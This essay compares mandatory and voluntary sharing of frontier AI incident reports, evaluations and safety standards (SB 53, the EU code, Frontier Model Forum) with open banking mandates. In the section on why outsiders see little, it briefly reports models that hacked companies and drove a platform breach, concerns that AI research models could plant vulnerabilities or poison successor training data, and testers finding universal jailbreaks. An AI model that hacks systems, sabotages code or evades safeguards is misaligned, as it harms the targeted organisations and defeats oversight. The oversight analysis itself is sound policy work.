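# Mandatory and voluntary participation in sharing frontier AI incidents, evaluations and safety standards

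## What is shared, and what makes participation mandatory

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The group is small and its membership changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a statement from the developers' own industry association, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that companies have widely deployed for at least twelve months. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) instead defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

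Developers of frontier AI models learn a good deal about how those models fail while building them. Regulators, government testers, rival companies and the public can all use this knowledge. Developers share some of it because the law requires them to, and some voluntarily. Governments have faced the same choice between mandatory and voluntary sharing in open banking, where a bank shares a customer's data with another firm at the customer's request. Some countries required banks to take part, while others left it to the market.

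### Why outsiders see so little

When a model misbehaves after release, the evidence is public because users complain, researchers run their own tests, and journalists and competitors take an interest. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company that developed it produces no such evidence, so information gets out only when the company decides to disclose it.

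Internal versions are also often less restrained. Developers keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. They may also let a model change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) worry in particular about models that work on AI research, since a faulty or compromised one could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison its successor's training data.

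An internal-only research model was the main driver of the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists several similar episodes, including a test in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. Google disclosed that incident after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

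Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular, because regulators need information to oversee AI developers but can't compel developers to provide it without already having oversight powers. Regulators in other dangerous industries already have ways to get information. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

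*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signs of harm from a released system are scattered among cloud providers, downstream developers and users. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A scheme that takes reports only from developers will therefore probably miss a lot of the harm caused by released systems. However, the developer and its contractors may be the only ones who know about failures in training, testing and internal use.

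### Incident reports, model evaluations and safety standards

Discussions of "sharing safety information" tend to lump together three flows that have different senders, recipients and purposes.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, though each law defines its own narrower class. Under SB 53, the developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline is meant for emergency response, while the 15-day deadline mainly serves oversight. The public sees little of what is reported because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's annual report, due from January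 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

Incident reports can also be used for learning, meaning that other people change what they do so that the failure does not recur. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) looked at reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few try to combine learning with accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. A company that expects a fine has a reason not to report incidents. The goals also require reports of different events, since accountability is mostly about harm that has happened, whereas much of what can be learned comes from near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

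Model evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers can share evaluations with an outsider before anything has gone wrong, either by passing on their own results or by giving the outsider the model to test. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly.

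The government wants to understand how the models could affect national security, but the developer also benefits. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, access to non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for harmful content. The testers found ways to bypass the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

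The public gets a less detailed version. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Publishing the details of a safeguard could help someone evade it, and publishing how much computing power a company devotes to internal research could reveal its strategy to rivals or spur them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail. This division seems sensible, although it leaves the public relying on those who have seen the detail.

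Sharing safety standards means sharing an account of how a company works, or a promise to work in a certain way. The basic document is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, explain how it draws on national, international and industry standards, and comply with it. The purpose is largely to hold developers accountable by letting regulators, competitors and the public check their conduct against their published commitments. A common standard would also let outsiders compare companies, which raises the question of who writes it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a standards body of their own, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

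### Mandatory, conditional and voluntary participation

Participation is mandatory when a company has a legal duty to take part and faces a penalty if it does not, as with incident reporting under SB 53. According to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page by the regulator Cal OES, the state made participation mandatory because the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

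A statute's penalties may not cover everyone it requires to report. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to *large* frontier developers. The clause allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. A company whose model is big enough to make it a frontier developer, but whose revenue is less than $500 million, must report incidents but does not face these fines.

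Participation is conditional when joining is a choice but those who join accept set rules or receive a legal benefit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works this way. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on every company that provides such models, whether or not it signs the code, and the code is one approved way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that Meta had declined to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

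Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document as an equivalent for incident reporting. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal version. Once it does, failing to meet the federal requirements violates SB 53 until the developer revokes its declaration or the office withdraws the designation.

Voluntary participation carries no legal penalty for staying out or leaving. On September 29, 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's force fairly accurately. The accord is voluntary only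 in the legal sense, since a company that turns down the president may face other consequences.

### Four questions inside the word "mandatory"

A mandatory scheme could require a company to join, report a given event, follow a set format, or accept verification. It helps to consider these requirements separately because a law can impose some without the others, as SB 53 does.

The California act applies to any company that trains a large enough model. Companies don't have to register, which Kwon and Casper consider a weakness because the state has no list of the companies it is supposed to oversee. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, does require registration.

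A company covered by the act must report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, but not most of what an engineer would call a failure. For its less powerful models, the act says that reports are "encouraged, but not required".

The incident form is short. It requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act doesn't prescribe what these summaries contain, and a developer may propose its own "reasonable schedule" in place of the default of every three months. The format of reports affects whether they can be compared. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template concentrates on identifying the product, down to serial and version numbers, while one from the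 OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, focuses more on how and where the system was used, so two reports on the same failure might have little in common.

Kwon and Casper observe that under the two state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, the regulator receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying evaluation data, and has no independent means of checking them. SB 53 does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers, so lying carries some risk for a company. But outsiders inspect a company's systems only if it invites them, as some companies do. Charnock and colleagues mention a researcher from METR, an independent AI evaluator, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. No statute required that exercise, and it went further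 on verification than either state law does.

### Company coverage and event coverage

A scheme's reach has two measures. Company coverage is the share of relevant companies that take part. Event coverage is the share of relevant events that the scheme learns about. (Wei and Heim use "coverage" in another sense, for the range of people from whom a system seeks reports.)

In one case study, the US railroad regulator set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, modelled on a successful one in aviation, but only 23 of the country's 800 railroad companies joined, which is company coverage of under 3%. In another, a study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems, which is very high event coverage. Neither kind of coverage implies the other, since every frontier developer could join a scheme and report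 almost nothing to it.

Event coverage is also much harder to measure, because measuring it requires estimating how many events went unreported, using evidence other than the reports themselves. For a model in internal use, there may be no such evidence, in which case a regulator who receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no events or the company did not report them.

The answer also depends on which events ought to count, and here the industry has a proposal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, separates three activities that people often treat as one:

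| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

These categories do not neatly match the three flows. A description of a new jailbreak could go to competitors as information sharing and, if someone used it to cause serious enough harm, to a regulator as an incident report. The categories also do not match the division between voluntary and mandatory participation, since the Forum accepts that companies may choose to report incidents to an authority. The brief is still useful on response, because a law that requires reports does not ensure that anyone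 is able to act on them.

The Forum concludes from its scheme that mandatory reporting should have precise, fairly narrow triggers and that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. It runs one such channel under an agreement of March 2025, through which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has already led to concrete safety improvements at member firms. The pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

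The Forum is an industry body funded by its members' fees, with their representatives on its board. A broader reporting duty would bind those members, among others, so the Forum's preference for narrow duties is unsurprising, though it could still be right. Wei and Heim, who reviewed other industries, also found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and they warn that too low a threshold can swamp a system with reports. However, they add that near-miss reporting could be mandatory, and Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want a legal duty to report all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity.

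The case for compulsion therefore has to be made separately for each flow. For incidents, the question is whether a legal duty would bring out those that developers now keep to themselves, or mostly make their reports more guarded. Model evaluations already reach government testers by agreement, so the question is whether agreement gives them enough access, early enough, from every developer that matters. For safety standards, it is whether a voluntary standard can do much about companies that refuse to adopt it.

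## Open banking uptake with and without a mandate

Open banking is useful for comparing mandatory and voluntary sharing because governments have tried both. A bank knows more about its customers' finances than its competitors do and has commercial reasons to keep that knowledge to itself.

How well mandatory and voluntary schemes have worked depends on whether one measures supply (how many institutions connect to the system) or demand (how many customers use it). A mandate directly affects only supply, because a government can make a bank build a connection but customers still decide whether to use it.

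### How a request works

Suppose a customer applies for a loan from an online lender that knows nothing about her. Her bank can see her wages arriving, her regular bills and any overdrafts. Open banking lets her pass this information to the lender in four steps:

1. The lender tells the customer which data it wants, such as her recent transactions, and she consents to share them.
2. The bank checks that the request really comes from its customer and, in regulated systems, that the lender is an authorized firm.
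3. The lender's computer system requests the data through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one computer system to request data or actions from another.
4. The bank's system returns the data in a set format, and the lender uses them to decide whether to lend and at what price.

This is "read access". Some systems also offer "write access", which lets the outside firm act on the account, usually by starting a payment. One consent can lead to many API calls, because a budgeting app may keep checking a customer's accounts for months.

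Technology firms were collecting bank data long before banks offered APIs. In "screen scraping", a customer gives an app her online banking password, and the app logs in as her and copies her account data. The method is insecure and unreliable, as Babina, Bahaj and colleagues explain in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2024), but it doesn't need the bank's cooperation.

### Who had to take part

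Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues (2026) sort national policies into three types in *Opening doors to open finance*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Under a prescriptive policy, banks must share data when a customer consents, often through a standard API, and the firms that receive the data must register with a supervisor. Under a facilitative policy, the authorities publish guidelines and recommended practices, but banks can ignore them. Under a market-driven policy, no explicit rule requires or forbids sharing, and companies make their own arrangements.

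The United Kingdom and the European Union both mandated open banking, but they designed their mandates differently. In 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered banks to let customers share their account data with authorized firms by 2018. The nine largest banks had to pay for and build a common system with one API standard and a central directory. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks in every member state to give authorized firms access to payment accounts, both to read data and to start payments. EU regulators did not supply a technical standard, so banks could comply in different ways.

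Australia and Brazil also made sharing compulsory, according to Babina and colleagues, who built a database of policies in 168 countries. They used laws and other official documents where available, and two of the researchers independently classified each country. Australia's scheme, the Consumer Data Right, is unusual because it is meant to cover the whole economy, not just banking.

Neither South Korea nor India is a clear example of a mandate, which matters because Korea has the highest uptake of any country in the comparison by Eroglu and colleagues. They describe both countries' frameworks as similar to the early mandated ones, but don't say which institutions the law binds in either. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre that tracks these policies, doesn't classify Korea and calls India "regulation-led". That category is looser than mandatory, since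 a regulator can design and license a system without forcing banks to join it.

Singapore and Hong Kong take a facilitative approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published an "API Playbook" with data standards and principles for governance and consent. Singapore's SGFinDex service lets people collect their financial data from several institutions in one place. Hong Kong's regulator introduced its framework in phases, starting with information about banks' products and moving on to customers' accounts and transactions. It set expectations for banks but did not require them to take part.

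Purely voluntary government schemes are rare. By October 2021, 49 of the 168 countries had adopted their main open banking policies. Babina and colleagues found that 88% of the countries that had decided whether to make banks share data required it. Many of these are EU members, which all adopted the same directive. Researchers therefore have few voluntary schemes to compare with the mandates.

### The US rule

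The United States has had a legal basis for an open banking mandate since 2010 but has never enforced one. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, gives consumers a right to their financial information and lets them authorize others to obtain it. For more than a decade no regulation implemented this right, and banks and technology firms instead made bilateral agreements, often through companies called aggregators that connect apps to many banks at once.

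The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finally issued a rule in October 2024. It would apply to banks and other deposit-takers with at least $850 million in assets, along with certain nonbanks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. They would have to provide 24 months of transactions, account terms and some personal account information. The largest institutions were due to comply in April 2026 and smaller ones later.

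Forcht Bank and other plaintiffs sued over the rule, and the CFPB, under new leadership, began to reconsider it in August 2025. The CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page records that a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates on October 29, 2025. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". Because of the suspension, the first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without effect.

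In August 2026 the CFPB sent a replacement proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, without publishing the text. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) expects much argument over whether banks may charge for access, but says the basic duty to build a way of sharing data will probably survive in some form. For now, the US system is market-driven. Eroglu and colleagues classify it that way, although CCAF classifies it as regulation-led because of the CFPB's rulemaking.

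The statutory right already existed and a binding rule was always possible, so American banks were not sharing data purely out of goodwill. Screen scraping probably mattered too. Apps could log in with customers' passwords and collect data even if a bank refused to offer an API, so banks may have preferred a connection they could control.

### What the uptake figures count

Six countries have published figures that give some indication of open banking use. The British figure below comes from a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that Babina and colleagues analyzed, and the rest come from Eroglu and colleagues.

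| Country | Are banks obliged to share? | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Unclear | December 2023 | 36 million, nearly 70% of the population | Subscribers, with some double counting |
| Brazil | Yes | March 2025 | 55 API calls a month | Calls per user, though possibly per resident |
| Australia | Yes | December 2025 | About 13 API calls a month | Banking calls divided by the whole population |
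| India | Unclear | Early 2025 | More than 100 million | Consents to share data for lending |
| United Kingdom | Yes | February 2020 | Slightly over 13% | Surveyed account holders who used an open banking service |
| United States | No | 2024 | 94 million | Accounts on the main industry standard |

These figures can't be used to rank the countries because they count different things. Korea's subscribers, who had registered 194 million accounts in total, include people who signed up at several institutions, and each sign-up may count separately. India's figure counts consents, and one person can give many. The American figure comes from an announcement by the Financial Data Exchange, the body behind the industry's API standard, and a person with a checking account and two credit cards could be counted three times. In their chart of users, Eroglu and colleagues use the number of currently active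 consents for Brazil but a running total for the US, which doesn't fall when people stop using a service.

API calls are a worse measure of how many people take part, because software makes most of them in the background. The Australian figure comes from 374 million calls in one month and a population of 28.2 million. A few people using apps that make many calls could produce the same figure as many people using apps that make few. The Indian call data in the same comparison are estimates, made by multiplying the number of new consents by ten.

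It is unclear whether Brazil's 55 calls are per user or per resident. Eroglu and colleagues give the figure "per user" in a sentence about per capita use, but their chart shows calls per capita. A rough check suggests that the chart is right. *Open Finance Evolves Beyond Banking as Global Models Diverge*, an overview by the consultancy BFC, reports 102 billion calls in Brazil in 2024. That is about 40 a month for each of the country's roughly 210 million residents, or about 120 for each of the 70 million users that BFC reports. If 55 is a per-resident figure, it is about four times Australia's, but a per-user figure can't be compared with Australia's without knowing how many Australians use the system.

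BFC's figures also show the gap between supply and demand. Brazil has about 800 connected institutions, but a country could have that many and hardly any users. The British figure is old, from when the system had been running for only about two years, and Eroglu and colleagues report that use has grown since. But the British figure is the only one in the table based on asking a representative sample of people whether they use the service. It probably undercounts users, since many people don't know when an app relies on open banking.

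Another problem with using these countries to judge mandates is that they include few voluntary schemes. Eroglu and colleagues compared the members of the G20, a group of large economies, that had data, which were the six in the table and Türkiye. Of these, only the US is market-driven, and none is facilitative. The comparison leaves out Singapore and Hong Kong, the obvious tests of a well-organized voluntary scheme.

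### What changes after a country adopts a policy

Babina and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the effects of open banking policies across countries. To see whether the policies bring new companies into finance, they measured venture capital investment in financial technology companies ("fintechs"). They followed 21 countries from 2011 to 2021, choosing those with at least five fintech deals in the previous decade so that the data would be reasonably complete. Three of the 21 (Canada, China and the United States) adopted no policy in that period.

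Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a country after it adopts a policy with the change over the same years in countries of the same region that have not adopted one. In simplified form, they estimate

log(1 + F) = β·P + γ·log(1 + N) + country effect + region-and-year effect + error

where F is the number of fintech deals in a country in a given year, N is the number of other venture capital deals, and P is 1 after the country has adopted a policy and 0 before. The country effect removes lasting differences, such as one country always having more venture capital than another. The region-and-year effect removes booms and slumps that hit a whole region at once. The coefficient β is the change that remains.

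β was 0.31 for the number of deals, an increase of about 36%, and 0.87 for the amount invested, which means that investment more than doubled. The typical country in the sample had 19 fintech deals worth $89 million in a year, so the estimates imply about seven more deals and $125 million more investment annually.

Several checks support the result. Fintech investment had not been growing faster in the adopting countries before the policies took effect. Afterwards, venture capital outside fintech did not rise, and neither did investment in cryptocurrency companies, which have little use for bank data. The estimate depends somewhat on China, which had no policy. Excluding China lowers β for deals to 0.17, which is not significant at the 5% level.

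But this result doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion, because P equals 1 for any major open banking policy, whether it forces banks to share data or only encourages them to. Policies also tend to come as packages. Along with a duty on banks, a government may introduce a technical standard, a register of approved firms and shared infrastructure, as Türkiye did when it replaced a patchwork of market practices with local standards and a central system. Comparing a country before and after such a package shows the combined effect, but not how much of it was due to the duty.

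The study's cross-country part doesn't measure uptake either. Investment jumped as soon as countries passed their laws, often before customers could share any data. Investors expected people to use the new services, but fintech investors' expectations have sometimes been wrong.

The ideal test of compulsion would compare countries that were alike except in whether their policy was mandatory or voluntary. Babina and colleagues tried something close to this by allowing the estimated effect of a policy to differ according to whether it obliged banks to share data. In countries with a voluntary policy, they found an increase in log deals of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A duty to share added another 0.28, which was significant at the 5% level.

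This is evidence for mandates, but it is limited, and the paper calls it tentative. The paper counts EU members as a single country because one directive covers them all, which reduces the 21 countries to about a dozen independent cases. Few of those had a voluntary policy. The paper also tested three other features: whether fintechs had to share data in return, whether the regulator set technical specifications, and whether the policy went beyond payment accounts. None of these was significant by itself, and one significant result from four tests is weaker evidence than one from a single test.

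### A mandate on nine banks

Babina and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of a mandate by studying a separate British scheme for small and medium-sized businesses. It required the nine largest banks to share data on a business's current account, loan repayments and credit cards with other lenders if the business agreed. The scheme was due to start in April 2016, but technical problems delayed the first sharing until the second half of 2017.

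Only businesses with annual turnover below £25 million were eligible, so the researchers could compare them with slightly larger but otherwise similar firms before and after the sharing began. Their sample covered firms with turnover between £10 million and £40 million. Eligibility raised the chance that a firm would borrow from a new lender in a given year by 1.36 percentage points, about a quarter of the sample average of 5.3%.

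The whole effect came from customers of the nine banks. It was close to zero for eligible firms whose existing lenders were outside the mandate. A general improvement in small-business lending does not easily explain this difference, because it should have helped both groups. Forcing these banks to share data seems to have changed what their customers could do.

The study compares the mandatory scheme with no scheme at all, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the government had built the same system and invited the nine banks to join. It found that firms that already had a lender could get another more easily, but it detected no gain for firms that had none.

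### Whether a mandate is necessary

*Moving Markets Towards Open Finance*, a policy paper on emerging markets, argues that voluntary models are less likely to bring strong benefits for competition and financial inclusion. It notes that the world's most successful systems have involved some compulsion, and expresses regret that some emerging markets are still designing voluntary ones. Eroglu and colleagues accept that a mandate has generally helped to weaken established banks' control over data, but see "no evidence to suggest that it is a necessary condition" for a level playing field.

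These positions are compatible, because a mandate can make success more likely without being necessary for it. The two papers also concern somewhat different outcomes. The case for compulsion in emerging markets is about whether competition and inclusion improve. Eroglu and colleagues make their remark while discussing fairness between banks, which must share their data, and large technology companies, which mostly need not. A mandate that binds only the banks could even put them at a disadvantage.

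The most successful open banking systems are mandatory, but this is limited evidence that mandates increase uptake. If nearly nine in ten national policies oblige banks to share data, most successes and most failures would be mandatory even if the obligation made no difference. Measuring its effect requires comparing the success rates of mandatory and voluntary schemes, and too few voluntary schemes have good data to do this.

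Eroglu and colleagues report, however, that adoption can be slower where regulation is light, and they regard mandatory technical standards as a prerequisite for a system that can grow. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* likewise lists a lack of standardization among the obstacles to wider use in the US. But a government could, at least in principle, let banks choose whether to take part and require those that do to use the same standard.

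There is good evidence that a legal right alone does not lead many consumers to share their data. General data protection laws already give many people a right to move their personal data between companies, but Eroglu and colleagues cite surveys showing that few know about it or use it. The process is complicated, and people worry about the risks. Open banking has done much better by working in the background of a service that people already want.

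Even then, customers can be slow to adopt open banking. In a survey of about 2,000 smartphone users in India, only 12% had heard of account aggregators, the intermediaries that transfer data between institutions, and 20% were willing to share their financial data. Of the loan applicants, 10% had used the system. In Brazil, 27% of respondents said they would share data in return for benefits such as better loan terms or a higher credit limit.

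CCAF's *Regulatory Considerations for Enabling Open Finance in EMDEs* (2026), a guide for emerging market and developing economies, similarly warns that an open finance system, whether created by a mandate or by the market, may underperform if the main participating institutions see no lasting value in it. A bank that sees no such value can comply with a mandate by building an interface that technically works and doing nothing to make it useful.

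### Other explanations for high uptake

The ability to make payments is probably the strongest alternative to mandates as an explanation for higher uptake. Eroglu and colleagues observe that systems which only let apps read data may attract a small group of financially savvy people, while those that also allow payments grow faster. They suggest that heavy use in Brazil may reflect the easy connection with the country's instant payments system. People make payments more often than they apply for loans or rearrange their budgets.

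The effect of allowing payments is difficult to separate from the effect of a mandate, because the two usually come together. Babina and colleagues found that 95% of the countries that had decided what their systems would do allowed both data sharing and payments. A country with a mandate and high uptake is therefore almost certain to allow payments. Countries with a mandate but no payments, or with a voluntary scheme that includes payments, would help separate the two effects, but there are hardly any.

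Eroglu and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of open banking in Korea partly to a mature digital payments system and to popular personal finance apps that had already connected to earlier forms of open banking. In such a country, suppliers and customers would already be partly prepared for an open banking law, but the same law could take years to have a visible effect where few people bank on their phones.

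How concentrated a country's banking market is may affect both which policy it chooses and how well that policy works. If a few banks hold most accounts, a regulator can reach most customers by ordering only those banks to take part, as the UK did with nine. Those banks also have the most to lose from new competitors, so they have more reason to refuse if the scheme is voluntary. In the US, which has thousands of banks, a single refusal would matter less, but a mandate would cover far more institutions and cost more to supervise.

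Customers' attitudes may also explain some of the apparent effect of open banking policies. Babina and colleagues found that countries where people were more comfortable with their bank sharing data with fintechs tended to adopt these policies earlier. People in those countries would presumably have been more willing to use a voluntary system too.

The evidence for mandates is therefore strongest on the supply side, where a few large companies hold the data and would rather not share them. The British business lending study shows that a mandate made a difference in that situation. The evidence that mandates by themselves bring in customers is much weaker, and sharing reached 94 million American accounts before any bank had to comply with a rule.

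## Technical standards and trust in open banking

The EU required banks to share data but set no common format. American companies wrote a common format, though no rule required banks to share data, and the UK required its nine largest banks to share data in a common format. The format matters because it largely determines how much work an outside firm must do before it can use a bank's data. A law on AI incidents can, like the EU's banking rules, require reports without prescribing a common form.

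### Who writes the standard

The nine British banks had to agree on an API standard, data formats and security protocols, and to fund a body to oversee the introduction of the standards and help firms use them. A developer who has written software for one of these banks can therefore connect to the other eight with little extra work. Australia later copied the model, starting with its four major banks, according to *Open Banking Goes to Washington* (Colangelo, 2024), a paper on what the US could learn from Europe.

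The EU's directive, PSD2, left banks more freedom. A bank could build an API or let outside firms in through the interface that its own customers use. If it built an API, it also had to provide a fallback for when the API failed. Industry groups wrote the technical standards, and banks have mostly converged on two. The Berlin Group, one of these industry groups, claims that its standard accounts for 80% of the APIs built under the directive. But Lux and Zhao (2025), in *Open Banking*, a Georgetown University review, point out that banks have interpreted the standards as they saw fit. Two banks that nominally follow the same standard may still require different software.

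The European Commission considered a single standard when it proposed changes to the directive in 2023, but decided that the costs would outweigh the benefits because banks would have to discard working interfaces and a standard fixed by law might keep out better ones. The CFPB gave a similar reason for not writing its own standard, warning that detailed coding requirements could lock in the technology of 2023 for decades. A regulator can reduce this risk by leaving the details to a specialist body that updates them, which is roughly what the UK did.

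In the US, banks, aggregators, fintechs, payment networks and consumer groups jointly write a royalty-free standard through the Financial Data Exchange (FDX). Adoption is voluntary. *Building Open Finance* (Arner, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) explains that access to customer data in the US depends on contracts, so even a bank that adopts the standard can refuse a particular app or set conditions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 proposal would have left industry to write the standards, but would have treated conformity with a suitable one as evidence that a bank was complying with the rule.

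A common system can also shut out newcomers. Lux and Zhao report that only the 15 institutions contributing to Singapore's SGFinDex, plus a government ministry, can use its data. Singapore had about 1,580 fintech firms in 2022.

### The arithmetic of integration

Suppose 20 apps want data from 10 banks, and each bank has designed its own API. Every app needs separate software for every bank, which means building and maintaining up to 10 × 20 = 200 connections. With a common standard, each bank and each app implements it once, which makes 10 + 20 = 30 implementations.

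Linking m banks to n apps takes m × n connections if each pair builds its own, but only m + n if they all use a shared standard, so the reduction grows with the market. With 100 banks and 200 apps, a shared standard reduces the number of connections from 20,000 to 300. This matters most to a new app, which could serve every bank's customers after building one connection instead of 100.

Europe's partial convergence falls between these extremes. If each of the 10 banks uses one of two standards, and all 20 apps support both, the total is 10 + (2 × 20) = 50. This supports the Commission's view that most of the saving is possible without a single standard. But the calculation assumes that banks implement the standards faithfully. If every bank varies its standard, apps need adjustments for each bank and the total rises back towards 200.

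An aggregator can reduce the number of connections as much as a common standard does. It builds 10 connections to the banks, and the 20 apps each build one to the aggregator, for a total of 30 again. This helps explain how data sharing could spread in the US, which has thousands of banks, before any government imposed a standard. However, aggregators charge fees, and a handful of them serve the whole US market. Colangelo considers their potential dominance the only real competition problem in US open banking.

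### From passwords to APIs

In screen scraping, an app logs in with the customer's password and can see everything she can, including accounts unrelated to the service she wants. The bank may not know that a company is logging in instead of its customer, and if data leaks or money disappears, it may be unclear who is responsible. Banks also complain that frequent automated logins strain their systems.

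Fintechs have nevertheless kept using the method, even in countries with well-developed APIs. Lux and Zhao explain that it gives fintechs more freedom over what data they collect and how long they keep it. It also spares them the cost of negotiating with banks and, where the law requires it, obtaining accreditation.

With an API, the app never receives the customer's password. The bank can limit the app to the data the customer agreed to share, keep a record of each request, and cut off one app without affecting the others. APIs also seem to be much more reliable. The Australian company Frollo found connection problems in 0.5% of attempts through open banking, compared with 22% for screen scraping. Frollo sells open banking services, so it has an interest in the result, but the difference is very large. The figures compare two technologies, so they don't show whether banks build better APIs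 when the law forces them to.

Scraping in the US seems to have increased after 2019, even though its share of access attempts fell. The CFPB estimated that this share had fallen by a third since 2019, but also that total attempts roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. If both estimates cover about the same period, the number of scraping attempts rose by about a third, because two-thirds of the earlier share of twice as many attempts is 1.33 times the original number. APIs accounted for most of the growth in total attempts. Colangelo takes scraping's falling share as a sign that the market was already abandoning the practice, and Lux and Zhao infer that far fewer people now depend on it, but the falling share alone does not support either conclusion.

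### How well the APIs work

Both papers cite a study of PSD2 for the European Commission. It estimated that outside firms spent €140 million maintaining older systems because banks' APIs did not work properly, and another €35 million on problems with access. Banks spent about €2.2 billion setting up the APIs. Outside firms complained that the APIs were too poor for even basic services, while banks complained that few people used them.

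Most outside firms consider the UK's standardized system particularly effective, according to Colangelo. Eroglu and colleagues also credit it with lower integration costs, but they cite a 2017 document, which is weak evidence of how the system performed because the regulator had only just ordered the banks to build it.

Türkiye replaced a mix of market practices with local standards and a central system, which allows a comparison within one country. Eroglu and colleagues report that the old methods had made it difficult to connect companies' systems, and that the reform made the rollout more structured and reduced friction for participants. But they give no failure rates or integration costs from before or after the change.

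Brazil has both a mandate and standardized APIs, but it still has problems. In a survey cited by Zetta (2024), a Brazilian industry association, 55% of people who had used open finance to make payments named unavailability or errors as the main problem, and 45% thought they could not trust the balances that an app showed for their other accounts. A common format makes it easier to connect to a bank, but it doesn't keep the bank's servers running or its data up to date. The CFPB therefore proposed in 2023 to require a bank's interface to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests within 3.5 seconds.

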